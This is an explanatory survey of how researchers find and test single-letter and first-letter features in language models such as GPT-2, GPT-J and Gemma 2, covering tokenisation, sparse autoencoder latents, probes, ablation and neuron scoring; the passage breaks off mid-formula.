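# Single-letter and first-letter features in language models: how to find them and test what they track

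## Tokens, letters and sparse features

Language models such as GPT-2 and Gemma read and write text in small chunks called tokens, and interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside these models represent. Some units in the models seem to respond to spelling. They switch on for tokens that begin with a particular letter or a capital, or for the token that opens a word. These units are useful for testing interpretability tools because anyone can check whether a word starts with L. If a tool describes a letter unit incorrectly, its descriptions of vaguer features shouldn't be trusted either.

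*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined a sparse autoencoder for layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that splits the model's internal activity into parts called latents, about 16,000 in this case. Latent 7657 looks simple from the passages on which it fires most strongly. The website Neuronpedia collects these passages, which include "LC, an aluminum boat", "LIFT and LF-Net" and a line about somebody's sister Louise.

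This evidence fits "starts with L", but it also fits "starts with a capital L" and "a word begins here, and it begins with L". Every sample is also a name or an acronym, so the latent could track the word's role in its sentence. And since the model is trained to predict the next token, the latent might have more to do with an L that the model is about to output than with the one it has just processed.

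Chanin and colleagues interpret a second latent in the same autoencoder, number 7112, as the lowercase partner of 7657. Its samples include the "la" in the middle of the Slavic word "naplaćuje" and the "li" at the end of the surname "Søli", so for 7112 the L only has to start the token, not the written word. Three samples of "Louise" and "LIFT" are not enough to show whether the same is true of 7657.

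### What the model receives

A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into these chunks, called tokens, before the model runs. GPT-2's tokeniser uses byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text into a new symbol. Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025), in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, run it on the toy string "aaabdaaabac". Merging "aa", then "ab", then the two resulting symbols shortens the string from eleven symbols to five. On real text, byte-pair encoding usually leaves common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces. GPT-2's final vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

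A capital letter and its lowercase form are unrelated symbols to this procedure, and a space usually sticks to the word after it. Interpretability papers often write that leading space as an underscore. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *bpe blues*, typed one word into GPT-2's tokeniser in four ways:

| As written | Tokens | Token numbers |
|---|---|---|
| farther, after a space | _farther | 18485 |
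| Farther, after a space | _F + art + her | 376, 433, 372 |
| Farther, at the start of a paragraph | F + art + her | 37, 433, 372 |
| farther, with no space before it | f + art + her | 69, 433, 372 |

Only the most ordinary form is a single token. The other three contain the token "art", which begins with A but is in the middle of a word that begins with F. If a unit fires on both this "art" and the noun "art" after a space, it tracks something about the start of the token. If it fires only on the noun, it may track something about the start of the word, the meaning, or just the space.

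Single-letter tokens are similarly ambiguous. *What do tokens know about their characters* (Kaushal and Mahowald, 2022) shows that the GPT family's tokeniser splits "dictionary" into "d" and "ictionary" when no space precedes it, but keeps it as one token, "_dictionary", when a space does. So a unit that fires on the token "d" may be responding to a lone letter, such as a variable name, or to the start of a longer word.

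Testing for word starts requires a rule for labelling them. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), a study that includes Pythia models, counts a token as a word start if it decodes to a space followed by letters. This rule is easy to apply and right for most running text. But it would miss the "F" at the start of a paragraph beginning with "Farther" in GPT-2, because a word after a line break has no leading space.

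Comparisons between variants need the same care. Simon Willison's weblog gives GPT-2's token IDs as 464 for "The" and 262 for "_the". This pair is a bad test of capitalisation because the capital and the leading space change together. "Example" (16281) and "_Example" (17934) differ only in the leading space.

Other models split words differently. In the tokeniser outputs in *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026), Gemma 2 keeps "running", "Running" and "RUNNING" as one token each, while Llama 3 splits "RUNNING" into "RUN" and "NING", and Mistral splits it into "R", "UN" and "NING". Of these three models, only Mistral starts "RUNNING" with a single-letter token, so a word list balanced for one model needs checking again for another. Gemma 2 splits "RuNnInG" into "Ru", "N", "n", "In" and "G", so a single word can contain several single-letter tokens.

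Punctuation adds more variants. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, count 22 distinct tokens across a set of variants of "strawberry" in GPT-4's tokeniser, including "(str" with the bracket attached. Whether "(str" starts with S is a matter of definition. Chanin and colleagues avoid the question by keeping only tokens made of English letters with an optional leading space.

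The case problem is different in at least one tokeniser design. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026) describes a tokeniser that puts a marker for title case or full capitals before a word and lowercases the word itself, so that "ash", "Ash" and "ASH" can share a vocabulary entry. In a model with such markers, a unit for capitals could fire only on the marker and never on the letter.

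After tokenization, the model receives only numbers. Each number selects a row in a table of trained vectors, and the row for 18485 enters the network when the text contains "_farther". Nothing about 18485 indicates an F or a relation to 376 or 37. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, describe a token as a discrete symbol "with no internal structure". A standard model learns a good deal about letters, but only from how tokens occur together in its training data. Rabe and colleagues built an exception, with an embedding layer that adds a vector for each of a token's first 16 bytes and so gives the model spelling information directly.

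Training makes the vectors for variants of a word more similar, but not identical. *Lost in Space* (2025) compared the vectors for tokens with and without a leading space in two sizes of Llama 3.1. The paired vectors overlapped more in the larger model but were still not fully interchangeable.

### From token vectors to predictions

The vector from the table is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer contains neurons. A neuron computes one number from the vector, which is large when the vector matches the neuron's weights, and adds its own fixed direction to the stream, scaled by that number. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next.

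Chanin and colleagues prompt a model for the first letter of a word. The prompt gives a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with "dog has the first letter:". A model that can do the task gives "_D" the highest logit at the final colon. The token "_dog" is several positions earlier, so information about its first letter has to move from there to the colon. In a quick survey, a unit that fires at "_dog" and a unit that fires at the colon could both look like "D units".

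According to the usual account, a model represents far more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the vector space and letting the directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. As a result, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which is why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

### The sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder of this kind takes the residual vector $a$ at one token and passes it through two equations:

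$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{a} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The first produces $f$, a list of activation strengths that has one entry per latent and is much longer than $a$. The second uses those strengths to rebuild the original vector as $\hat{a}$. The function $\sigma$ sets weak responses to zero. Latent 7657 belongs to the Gemma Scope autoencoders, the public set for Gemma 2. In these autoencoders, $\sigma$ is the JumpReLU function, which *Gemma Scope* (2024) defines with a separate learned threshold for each latent. With a threshold of 2, an input of 5 stays 5 and an input of 1.5 becomes 0.

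Training minimises a sum of two terms, which *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) sets out in a general form:

$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + S(f)$$

The squared distance on the left measures how much the rebuilt vector differs from the original. $S(f)$ is the sparsity penalty. For JumpReLU autoencoders, it is a constant times the number of non-zero latents; other designs penalize the sum of the activation strengths instead. L0 is the average number of non-zero latents per token. The autoencoder that contains latent 7657 has an L0 of 105, so fewer than 1% of its latents are active on a typical token.

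Without the sparsity penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct each vector from thousands of faintly active latents, none of which would mean much alone. With the penalty, an extra active latent lowers the loss only if it improves the reconstruction by more than it adds to the penalty. This tends to produce latents that a person can name, but the loss has no term for letters or anything else a person would recognise. If one latent for the word "short" can also represent "starts with S", using it alone gives a lower loss than using a separate latent for each. This causes feature absorption, in which a letter latent fails to fire on certain words because a narrower latent supplies its direction instead.

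### When a latent fires and what it writes

In the two equations, each latent $i$ has two separate sets of weights, a row $w_i$ in the encoder matrix and a column $d_i$ in the decoder matrix. The row determines when the latent fires, since $f_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot a + b_i)$. The column is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) writes the reconstruction as a constant plus a sum of terms $f_i d_i$.

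$w_i$ and $d_i$ often point in roughly the same direction, but the loss doesn't require them to. In a layer 3 autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fires on variants of the word "short" but whose decoder direction also contains some of the "starts with S" direction. A list of the latent's top examples would show that it fires on the word, but not that its decoder direction includes the letter.

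So the samples on Neuronpedia are evidence about the encoder. They show when 7657 fires and leave open what it adds to the model's vector. For that the researcher has to intervene, and the arithmetic is short. The autoencoder never rebuilds $a$ perfectly, so Chanin and colleagues add the leftover error, $a - \hat{a}$, back to the reconstruction, which returns the original vector exactly. If they now set $f_i$ to zero and keep the error fixed, the vector changes from $a$ to

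$$a - f_i d_i$$

and by nothing else. The encoder row has dropped out of the formula except through the strength $f_i$. A firing test and an intervention thus examine different halves of the latent, and a latent can pass one and fail the other.

Some autoencoders subtract $b_{dec}$ from the input before applying the encoder, as in the notation of *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, and others don't. The two conventions can express the same functions, but if activations are recomputed under a different convention from the one used in training, features will activate on the wrong tokens.

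### Probes, scores and ablation

Researchers usually judge a letter latent by comparing it with a probe, a simple classifier (typically logistic regression) trained on the model's activations to predict a label. To train one, researchers collect the residual vectors for some thousands of tokens, mark each "starts with L" or "does not", and fit one weight per entry of the vector. If the probe is right on tokens held out of the training, a weighted sum of the vector's entries can extract the information, but this does not establish that the model itself uses it. A k-sparse probe may use only $k$ neurons or latents. With $k = 1$ it can use only 7657 or 7112, and with $k = 2$ it can use both and so cover both cases of the letter.

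Precision is the share of a unit's firings that are correct. Recall is the share of correct cases on which it fires. Suppose a test set holds 200 tokens that start with L, and a latent fires 100 times, 90 of them on L-tokens. Its precision is 90/100, or 0.9, and its recall is 90/200, or 0.45. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.45}{0.9 + 0.45} = 0.6$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A latent can't get a high F1 by firing only on a few clear cases, which gives low recall, or by firing on every token, which gives low precision.

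These scores depend on the label as much as on the latent, so a low F1 can mean either that the latent is unreliable or that its label is wrong. Suppose 7657 fired on every token with an initial capital L and on no others, in a test set where half the L-tokens are capitalized. With the label "starts with L", it would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.67. With the label "starts with capital L", the same firings would have an F1 of 1.

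Ablation is the intervention from the previous passage. We set the unit to zero or another baseline, run the rest of the model, and measure the change in the output. Suppose that on the "dog" prompt, the logit for "_D" is 5 points above the average logit for the other letters. If ablating a latent at "_dog" cuts that lead to 2, the ablation effect is −3, and the latent was supporting the right answer on this prompt. If the lead stays at 5, the latent may still track the letter D accurately, but zeroing it alone made no difference to this answer.

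Studying a unit like 7657 takes four steps. The first is to find a candidate by searching for units that align with a probe or that separate L-tokens from other tokens. The second is to test how it fires on tokens that vary the letter, its capitalization, the leading space and the letter's position in the word, one at a time. The third is to ablate it and measure the effect on the model's output. The last is to check which other latents were active on the L-tokens where it did not fire.

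## How much models know about the letters in their tokens

A letter unit can respond to letters only if the model has learned something about them in training. Most researchers have looked for this knowledge first in a token's embedding, its row in the table of trained vectors. The embedding is a natural place to store spelling because a token's spelling doesn't depend on the surrounding sentence.

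### Spelling tokens out from their embeddings

Itzhak and Levy built a probe, SpellingBee, which is a small character-level language model. It takes one embedding from a pretrained model and writes out the token's letters one at a time, so the embedding of "cats" should produce c, a, t, s. They kept the embeddings fixed, trained the probe on 32,000 tokens and tested it on 1,000 others, using ten different splits. The probe spelled 32.9% of the unseen tokens correctly from GPT-2 Medium's embeddings and none from random vectors.

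Some of this success comes from related words. A probe that has learned to spell "dog" can easily spell "dogs". Itzhak and Levy therefore removed the 20 nearest neighbours of each test token from the training set, along with any word that shared a dictionary form with a test token. The score for GPT-2 Medium fell to 16.5%, so about half of the original result depended on training words closely related to the test tokens.

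The 16.5% is better read as a lower bound, because a low score on this probe doesn't prove that the letters are missing. CharacterBERT computes its word vectors from characters, yet under the same filters the probe spelled only 12.9% of its words. When Itzhak and Levy trained embeddings specifically for spelling, a new probe reached 93.5%.

### Whether a token contains a given letter

Kaushal and Mahowald asked an easier question, whether a token contains a given letter. For each letter, they trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that can respond to combinations of the embedding's entries as well as to their weighted sum. Half of the examples contained the letter, and words with the same dictionary form always went to the same side of the train-test split. They report an average F1 of 93.7 out of 100 for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and GPT-2's vocabulary,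 compared with 84.3 for GPT-2 and 48.4 for random embeddings.

The 93.7 figure is probably too high. In Kaushal and Mahowald's own breakdown by letter, U, A, O and E score between 83 and 86, and even the easiest letters score only a little over 93, so the average can't be 93.7. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) point out that the published figure matches the plotted score for the letter z alone. When they ran the same kind of test across the whole alphabet, the probe was right in 88.0% of cases for GPT-J and 79.4% for GPT-2. Both are still far above the 50% expected from guessing.

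Kaushal and Mahowald also ran a case-sensitive version, in which "cat" contains a "c" but "Cat" doesn't. GPT-J's reported score barely changed. This is weak evidence that the embeddings separate "c" from "C", because most of the negative examples contain neither form of the letter.

### A direction for each first letter

An MLP can extract information that the model may not be able to use easily. A linear probe is more restrictive. It predicts that a token has the letter if $w \cdot e + b$ is positive, where $e$ is the token's embedding, $w$ the learned weights and $b$ a constant. If the probe is accurate, $w$ is a direction in embedding space associated with the letter, and a researcher can add it to an embedding or subtract it.

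Watkins and Bloom, in a post on the forum LessWrong, trained 26 linear probes of this kind on GPT-J's embeddings. The probes detected whether a token contains a letter about as well as Kaushal and Mahowald's MLPs. GPT-J itself did much worse. When asked questions such as whether "_peace" contains a "g", it tended to answer yes whatever the letter, although it could often spell the same words correctly one letter at a time. So the probes could read information from the embeddings that GPT-J didn't use when it had to answer in a single step.

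Watkins and Bloom then switched to first letters, which GPT-J can name in one step after two worked examples. They trained 26 new probes, ignoring case and any leading space. They predicted a token's first letter by choosing the probe direction with the highest cosine similarity to the token's embedding, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way. This gave the right letter for 98.7% of the 46,893 tokens that consist only of English letters and an optional leading space. GPT-J's own answers were right for about 96.7% of a sample of more than 20,000 tokens.

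However, Watkins and Bloom scored the probes on the whole vocabulary, including the training tokens, so the 98.7% isn't comparable with results on unseen tokens. They mention overfitting as a concern, and Itzhak and Levy's score halved after they removed related words from their training set. Watkins and Bloom were more interested in whether GPT-J uses these directions, which they tested by editing the embeddings.

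### Editing the first letter

For each token, they took the probe direction for its actual first letter, scaled to length 1 ($\hat{w}$), and changed the embedding to

$$e' = e - k\,(e \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

With $k = 1$, the embedding has no component along that direction. With $k = 2$, the component is as large as it was originally but points the opposite way, and larger values of $k$ push it further that way. They replaced the token's embedding in the prompt with the edited one and asked GPT-J for the first letter again.

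At $k = 1$, GPT-J still answered correctly for about 94.5% of tokens. Watkins and Bloom offer an explanation under which the direction could still matter. For most tokens, the embedding has a slightly positive similarity with the probe for its own first letter and a slightly negative similarity with the other 25. The edit reduces the similarity with the right letter's probe to zero, which is still higher than 25 negative numbers. Their own method of choosing the closest probe also still gives the right letter for 74.4% of tokens after this edit. The result does rule out one simple account, in which GPT-J applies each probe's yes-or-no rule, because all 26 probes have a negative $b$ and so each would classify the edited token as not starting with its letter.

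At $k = 2$, GPT-J named the wrong first letter for 25.2% of 1,052 tokens. In 91% of those errors, it gave another letter from the same token, most often the second. For "_hatred", the answer changed from H to A. The answer for "_neg" didn't change from N to E until $k = 5$, and the answer for "_contact" was still C at $k = 29$, the largest value tested.

A large edit might break the embedding, so Watkins and Bloom also asked GPT-J to define the edited words. The definition of "_hatred" was still "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility toward someone or something" at $k = 10$, well after the first letter had changed. By $k = 100$, the definition was about a person who is a member of a group. They got similar empty definitions by pushing embeddings far enough in random directions, so results at very large $k$ reflect general damage to the embedding as well as the loss of a letter.

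Adding a letter is a more specific test, because general damage wouldn't make the model output one particular letter. Watkins and Bloom took 100 tokens, chose three wrong letters for each, and added a small multiple of each wrong letter's probe direction. GPT-J output the added letter in about 94% of the 300 trials, and in 98% after they scaled all 26 directions to the same length. With the M direction added, GPT-J gave M as the first letter of "_body" but still defined it as the physical structure of a living organism.

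The results depended heavily on the length of the added vector. For scale, GPT-J's embeddings lie about 1.0 from their average. Adding a vector of length 0.61 usually changed the letter and sometimes made the definition vaguer. The new letter almost never appeared at half that length and almost always appeared at twice that length, but the longer vector also turned many definitions into nonsense.

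Together, these edits show that GPT-J's first-letter answers depend on directions close to those of the probes. The answers probably also depend on something else, because Watkins and Bloom had to push an embedding about four times as far, on average, to change GPT-J's answer as to change which probe was closest.

### The disagreement about linear probes

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, seem to contradict this. They studied LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Amber-6.7B. For each of the first five letter positions, they trained a separate MLP to choose among the 26 letters and tested it on unseen tokens. They say in a footnote that they chose MLPs because a linear classifier couldn't extract character information from the embeddings. The footnote doesn't include the linear classifier's scores or the letter positions they tried it on.

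Even Hiraoka and Inui's MLPs recovered much less than complete spellings from token embeddings. For three of the models, accuracy was above 80% on the first letter and fell with each later position. Amber's accuracy was much lower even on the first letter. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that embeddings don't fully encode a token's characters.

Several differences in design make the two sets of scores hard to compare:

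| | Watkins and Bloom | Hiraoka and Inui |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-J | LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Amber-6.7B |
| Tokens | any length, either case, with or without a leading space | at least five letters, lowercase, with a leading space |
| Letter positions | first | first to fifth |
| Scored on | whole vocabulary, including training tokens | unseen tokens |

Hiraoka and Inui's tokens are probably harder as well. In a small model that Sato and Sasano trained, a probe that predicted whether a token contains a given letter was right 80.4% of the time on tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% of the time on tokens of seven or more.

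These differences could explain lower scores, but they don't easily explain why a linear classifier would fail completely on first letters. The newer models may store first letters in another form, the classifier may have been poorly fitted, or the footnote may refer mainly to later letters. Without numbers, we can't tell which explanation is right. The evidence is better for GPT-J. A direction that was only overfitted to a list of M-tokens would be unlikely to make GPT-J give M as the first letter of "_body", so at least part of GPT-J's first-letter information is linear. We don't yet know whether the same is true of the embeddings in Hiraoka and Inui's four models.

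### Whether the first letter is easier

How much letter knowledge a probe finds depends on whether it has to identify the letter's position. Kaushal and Mahowald's probes only had to tell whether a letter was anywhere in the token. They detected letters in first and second position almost equally often (95.2% and 94.5% of the time), and they still beat chance ten or more letters in.

In *Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models on Surface Information of Tokens*, Hiraoka and Okazaki (2024) tried to predict the letter at a given position, up to the tenth, from a token's embedding. With LLaMA2-7B's embeddings, accuracy was about 51% counting from the start of the token and 42% counting from the end. The first three letters were much easier to predict than those in the middle of long tokens, where accuracy fell below 50%. The last two letters were slightly easier than the first two, which they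 attribute to common endings such as "-ly".

Embeddings seem to hold more information about which letters a token contains than about their order, and the order is clearest near the start and end of the token. The first letter is easier to identify than those in the middle, as are letters near the end.

Hiraoka and Okazaki also report scores above 97% for detecting whether one string is part of another, even with older word vectors such as Word2Vec. These scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the test used all possible pairs of strings and almost none match, so a probe that always predicted "no" would also score very well. On a balanced version of the task, Kaushal and Mahowald got 86.6 for GPT-J, compared with 70.0 for random embeddings.

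### Where the rest of the spelling appears

LLaMA3-8B spells tokens much more accurately than a probe can from the model's embeddings. Given three worked examples, it spelled 94.4% of Hiraoka and Inui's test tokens without a mistake. The later layers must therefore add or recover spelling information that the probe doesn't get from the embeddings.

Hiraoka and Inui trained probes on the output of every layer to predict the next letter as a word is spelled out. For the third letter of "token", the text so far is "token: t o", and the probe has to predict "k" from the vector at the final "o". In most of the models, accuracy was fairly good in the early layers, dropped in the middle, then rose sharply at what they call the breakthrough layer. This layer is about 45% of the way through the network in LLaMA3-8B and later in Gemma-7B. In the upper layers, the probes predicted letters at all five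 positions almost perfectly.

Attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, is a likely explanation. In three of the four models, all except Amber, the breakthrough layer also has the highest average attention to the token being spelled.

These probes read the position where the model is about to write a letter, when the earlier letters are already in the text and can help with the guess. The results show that the model prepares the next letter in the middle and upper layers, but they don't measure how much of the spelling is present in the vector at "token" itself in each layer.

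### How models learn letters they never see

Predicting the next token doesn't obviously require information about spelling, but Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that this information helps a model connect the different ways a tokeniser can split the same word. They estimate that a long word such as "dictionary", with its inflections and misspellings, appears in over 200 different tokenisations in a large body of text. A model with information about the letters in its tokens can relate these tokenisations without learning each connection separately.

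They tested the idea on simple word vectors. When they split 5% of words into tokens in a random alternative way, the score of their letter probes rose from 63.2 to 66.0. At 50%, the score fell to 62.3, perhaps because each token then occurred too rarely in their small training set. The effect is small, and they didn't test it in a full language model.

Sato and Sasano trained nanoGPT, a small GPT-style model, from scratch on altered versions of a 10-billion-token sample of web text. They then probed its embeddings for whether each token contained a given letter. They matched the lengths of positive and negative examples, because a longer token is more likely to contain any given letter. When the model was trained on normal text, the probe's accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

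In one experiment, researchers replaced every letter in the text at random, which removed all words and meanings. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 58.2% with byte-pair encoding. It did drop to 50.0% when they used whole words as tokens. The merge rules of byte-pair encoding therefore carried some information about letters.

Because a tokeniser applies its merge rules in order, which token follows which depends partly on the letters inside them, even in random text. For example, the string "_abcd" can be split into "_a" and "bcd" if the rule that joins b and c comes before the one that joins c and d, or into "_ab" and "cd" if the order is reversed. Letter pairs that merge early rarely end up on opposite sides of a token boundary. Sato and Sasano tested this with a tokeniser whose rules they wrote themselves. Accuracy was 62.4%, and it fell to 50.1% when they swapped each token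 for a random one of the same length.

**Spelling rules.** English words rarely begin with "ck", and "tch" usually follows a short vowel. To isolate such patterns from merge rules, Sato and Sasano cut normal English text into pieces of three letters, so that "enterprise" became "_ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The effect depended heavily on whether a token started a word:

| Training text and tokeniser | Letter tested | Tokens that start a word | Tokens that continue a word |
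|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters, hand-written merge rules | first | 49.8% | 73.8% |
| Random letters, hand-written merge rules | second | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Random letters, hand-written merge rules | third | 90.6% | 72.5% |
| English, cut every three letters | any | 50.1% | 80.3% |
| English, byte-pair encoding | any | 75.3% | 86.2% |

The preceding token limits which letters can come next within a word, but a word's first token has no such constraint, and in the three-letter experiment the probe learned nothing about its letters. Merge rules alone also predicted a word's first letter no better than chance. This is surprising given Watkins and Bloom's results, in which first letters were the easiest to read.

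Larger models may learn the first letters of words from other sources. Training data contains alphabetical lists, dictionaries and words spelled out letter by letter, and Sato and Sasano acknowledge that they didn't fully remove these. Kaushal and Mahowald doubt that alphabetical lists are the main source, because their probes did almost as well on second letters. But the probing task didn't require identifying a letter's position, so the probes could easily have missed an advantage specific to first letters.

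Words that start alike sometimes have related meanings, as with "slip", "slide" and "slope". Sato and Sasano removed this link by replacing each vocabulary item with its own fixed random string, which preserved the grammar and meaning of the text but made the spelling arbitrary. Probe accuracy fell from 66.7% to 53.8%. In a narrower test, they made sure the letter next to the target differed between training and test tokens, so that a probe for L couldn't learn from "sl" words and then be scored on more of them. This lowered accuracy from 61.2% to between 57% and 58%. They attribute the drop to meaning, though a probe that relied on common endings such as "ly" would lose accuracy in the same way.

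An "s" often marks a plural and "ed" a past tense, so a token's grammatical role hints at its letters. When Sato and Sasano reduced words to their dictionary forms before training, accuracy was 58.2%, compared with a baseline of 61.2%. When they also stripped endings such as "-ly" and "-ful", it was 57.3%, compared with the same baseline. These differences are rough estimates because the paper is inconsistent about whether these models used whole words or byte-pair encoding, and because removing endings also changes the vocabulary.

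Models may not need much help learning the letters in their tokens. Itzhak and Levy started one model's training with embeddings that already contained spellings, and after 1,000 steps its loss was within 0.01 of a normal model's. Rabe and colleagues did find a benefit, equivalent to about 8% less computation, when they supplied spellings throughout training instead of only at the start.

### What a letter probe may really be reading

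These cues also let a probe be right about a letter without detecting the letter itself. The simplest cue is token length. In Sato and Sasano's test, matching the lengths of positive and negative examples lowered GPT-J's score from 88.0% to 84.0%. Length should matter less for first-letter probes, because a token of any length has exactly one first letter.

Affixes are a bigger problem. About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do. The tokens on which Kaushal and Mahowald's Y probe was most confident were "lly", "_selectively", "_subtly" and "_mechanically". For S, they were "_socialists", "_stocks" and "_suggestions", which are all plurals that start with S, so we can't tell from the list which property the probe had picked up. Kaushal and Mahowald tested how well grammar alone predicts letters by giving the probes only predicted parts of speech and name categories. The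 average score was 61.2, against 49.7 for the control. Grammar therefore explains some of the result for GPT-J, but far from all of it.

A first-letter probe may similarly rely on prefixes. A probe for U could do well by detecting negation in words like "unhappy" and "unfair". One check is to train it without any words that start with "um" or "ug", then test it on "umbrella" and "ugly". If it fails on those but succeeds on new "un-" words, it has mostly learned the prefix.

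First-letter probes also need checks for capital letters and leading spaces. Watkins and Bloom found that linear probes can detect both, as well as token length, so a first-letter direction could partly encode these properties if they were unevenly distributed in its training set. This matters when using a first-letter probe to search for latents, because a latent that matches a "starts with U" probe may detect only the prefix "un-".

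## Finding candidate letter units

A single public autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B has at least 16,000 latents, and a medium-sized GPT-2 has 98,304 neurons. A researcher can start from the units and read what each one fires on, or start from a label such as "starts with L" and score every unit against it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how these two approaches can give different answers. In its example, a search for units that cover pictures of tigers finds three, but one of them also covers cars. Similarly, a search for an L unit could return one that fires on every L-token and every digit.

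### Reading the strongest examples

The quickest way to notice a letter unit is to read its strongest examples on a dashboard, such as the Neuronpedia page for latent 7657. These examples don't show where the unit fires weakly or where it fails to fire on a token that has the letter.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders on a small one-layer model and studied a latent for Arabic script. When the latent was strongly active, 98% of the tokens were Arabic, but when it was barely active, only 25% were. Someone who read only the top passages would have thought the latent responded almost exclusively to Arabic. To avoid this, the researchers divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each. Across the latents they checked, the proposed interpretations fitted the higher intervals better than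 the lower ones.

For a letter unit, one would look in the lower activation intervals for tokens with the letter in second place, or for tokens that share only the capital. Weak firings on these tokens count as errors if the claim is that the unit fires only on L. They matter less to the output than strong firings, at least in a one-layer model, where a latent's effect on the logits is roughly proportional to its activation.

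Misses are a bigger problem, because a list of firings, however long, can't include a token on which the unit didn't fire. In a layer 3 autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent, number 6510, that classifies "starts with S" with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "_short", and the only way to find such a miss is to check each token in a list of S-tokens.

The text around the token also needs reading, because a unit whose dashboard highlights many short capital tokens may be tracking a kind of text rather than a letter. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that fires mainly on letters inside base64 strings, which encode data as seemingly random letters and digits. They found another that fires on DNA sequences, which are long runs of A, C, G and T.

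### Automatic labels

Many dashboards also carry a short description written by a language model. The model usually works from examples of the unit's firings, so its description has the same gaps as those examples. It may also describe their topic instead of their spelling. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism* quotes one such label from the Gemma 2 2B autoencoders, "references to specific tech products and their features". A labelling model could easily write something similar for a unit that tracks capital initials if the passages with the strongest firings were about phones. Searching the labels for the word "letter" is quick and worth doing, but finding nothing is weak evidence that no letter unit exists.

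Researchers can score a label by how well it predicts new activations. Bricken and colleagues gave the language model Claude only the label and asked it to predict a latent's activation on 540 tokens, then compared how the predicted and real values ranked the tokens. Half of the text came from across the latent's activation range. They note that an earlier method, which mixed top examples with random text, mostly tested whether a label could be used to distinguish large activations from zero. Even a good score may not distinguish between similar letter labels. If the sample contains few lowercase L-tokens, the labels "starts with L" and "starts with capital L" will lead to nearly the same predictions and scores.

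### Scoring every neuron against a label

Starting from the label avoids some of these problems, because the test text then includes tokens on which a unit should fire but doesn't. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, wrote several hundred yes-or-no labels for tokens, such as "is all capitals" or "contains a digit", and scored neurons against each one. If $v$ is a neuron's activation on each token and $y$ is 1 where the label applies and 0 elsewhere, the score is

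$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of tokens with the label and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. The fraction is the variance within the two groups divided by the overall variance. A score of 1 means the label accounts for all the variation in the neuron's activation, and a score of 0 means it accounts for none.

Suppose a text has ten tokens. A neuron's activation is 9 on the single letter "_L", 3 on "_lamp" and 0 on the other eight, none of which starts with L. The overall variance is 7.56. For the label "starts with L", $\beta$ is 0.2, the variance among the two L-tokens is 9 and the variance among the rest is 0, so the score is

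$$1 - \frac{0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 9}{7.56} \approx 0.76$$

The same activations score about 0.89 for the narrower label "is the single letter L". The neuron responds to both tokens, but the narrower label fits better because the neuron responds much more strongly to the lone letter. It therefore helps to score a candidate against several related labels before naming it.

The score ignores direction, so a neuron that is active on everything except L-tokens scores as well as one that is active only on them. The score is also lower when the label is rare. For example, a neuron that averages 5 on labelled tokens and 0.5 on all others, with a variance of 0.25 in each group, scores 0.93 if a fifth of the tokens have the label, but only 0.07 if one in a thousand does. A search with a fixed cutoff would find units for S and miss equally good units for X, so it is safer to rank the neurons separately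 for each letter.

### Alphabet neurons

Gurnee and colleagues describe a group of neurons they call alphabet neurons. Each responds most strongly to tokens that consist of one particular letter, and less strongly to tokens that begin with that letter. For 18 of the 26 letters, they found at least one alphabet neuron that recurs when the model is trained again from a different random start. Some letters have several near-duplicate neurons.

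To measure recurrence, they used five GPT-2 models that differ only in the random seed for training. They ran 100 million tokens of text through the models and computed the Pearson correlation between the activations of each neuron in the first model and each neuron in the other four. This correlation is 1 when two neurons' activations rise and fall in exact proportion. For each neuron $i$ in the first model, they kept the best match in each other model $m$ and subtracted a baseline:

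$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

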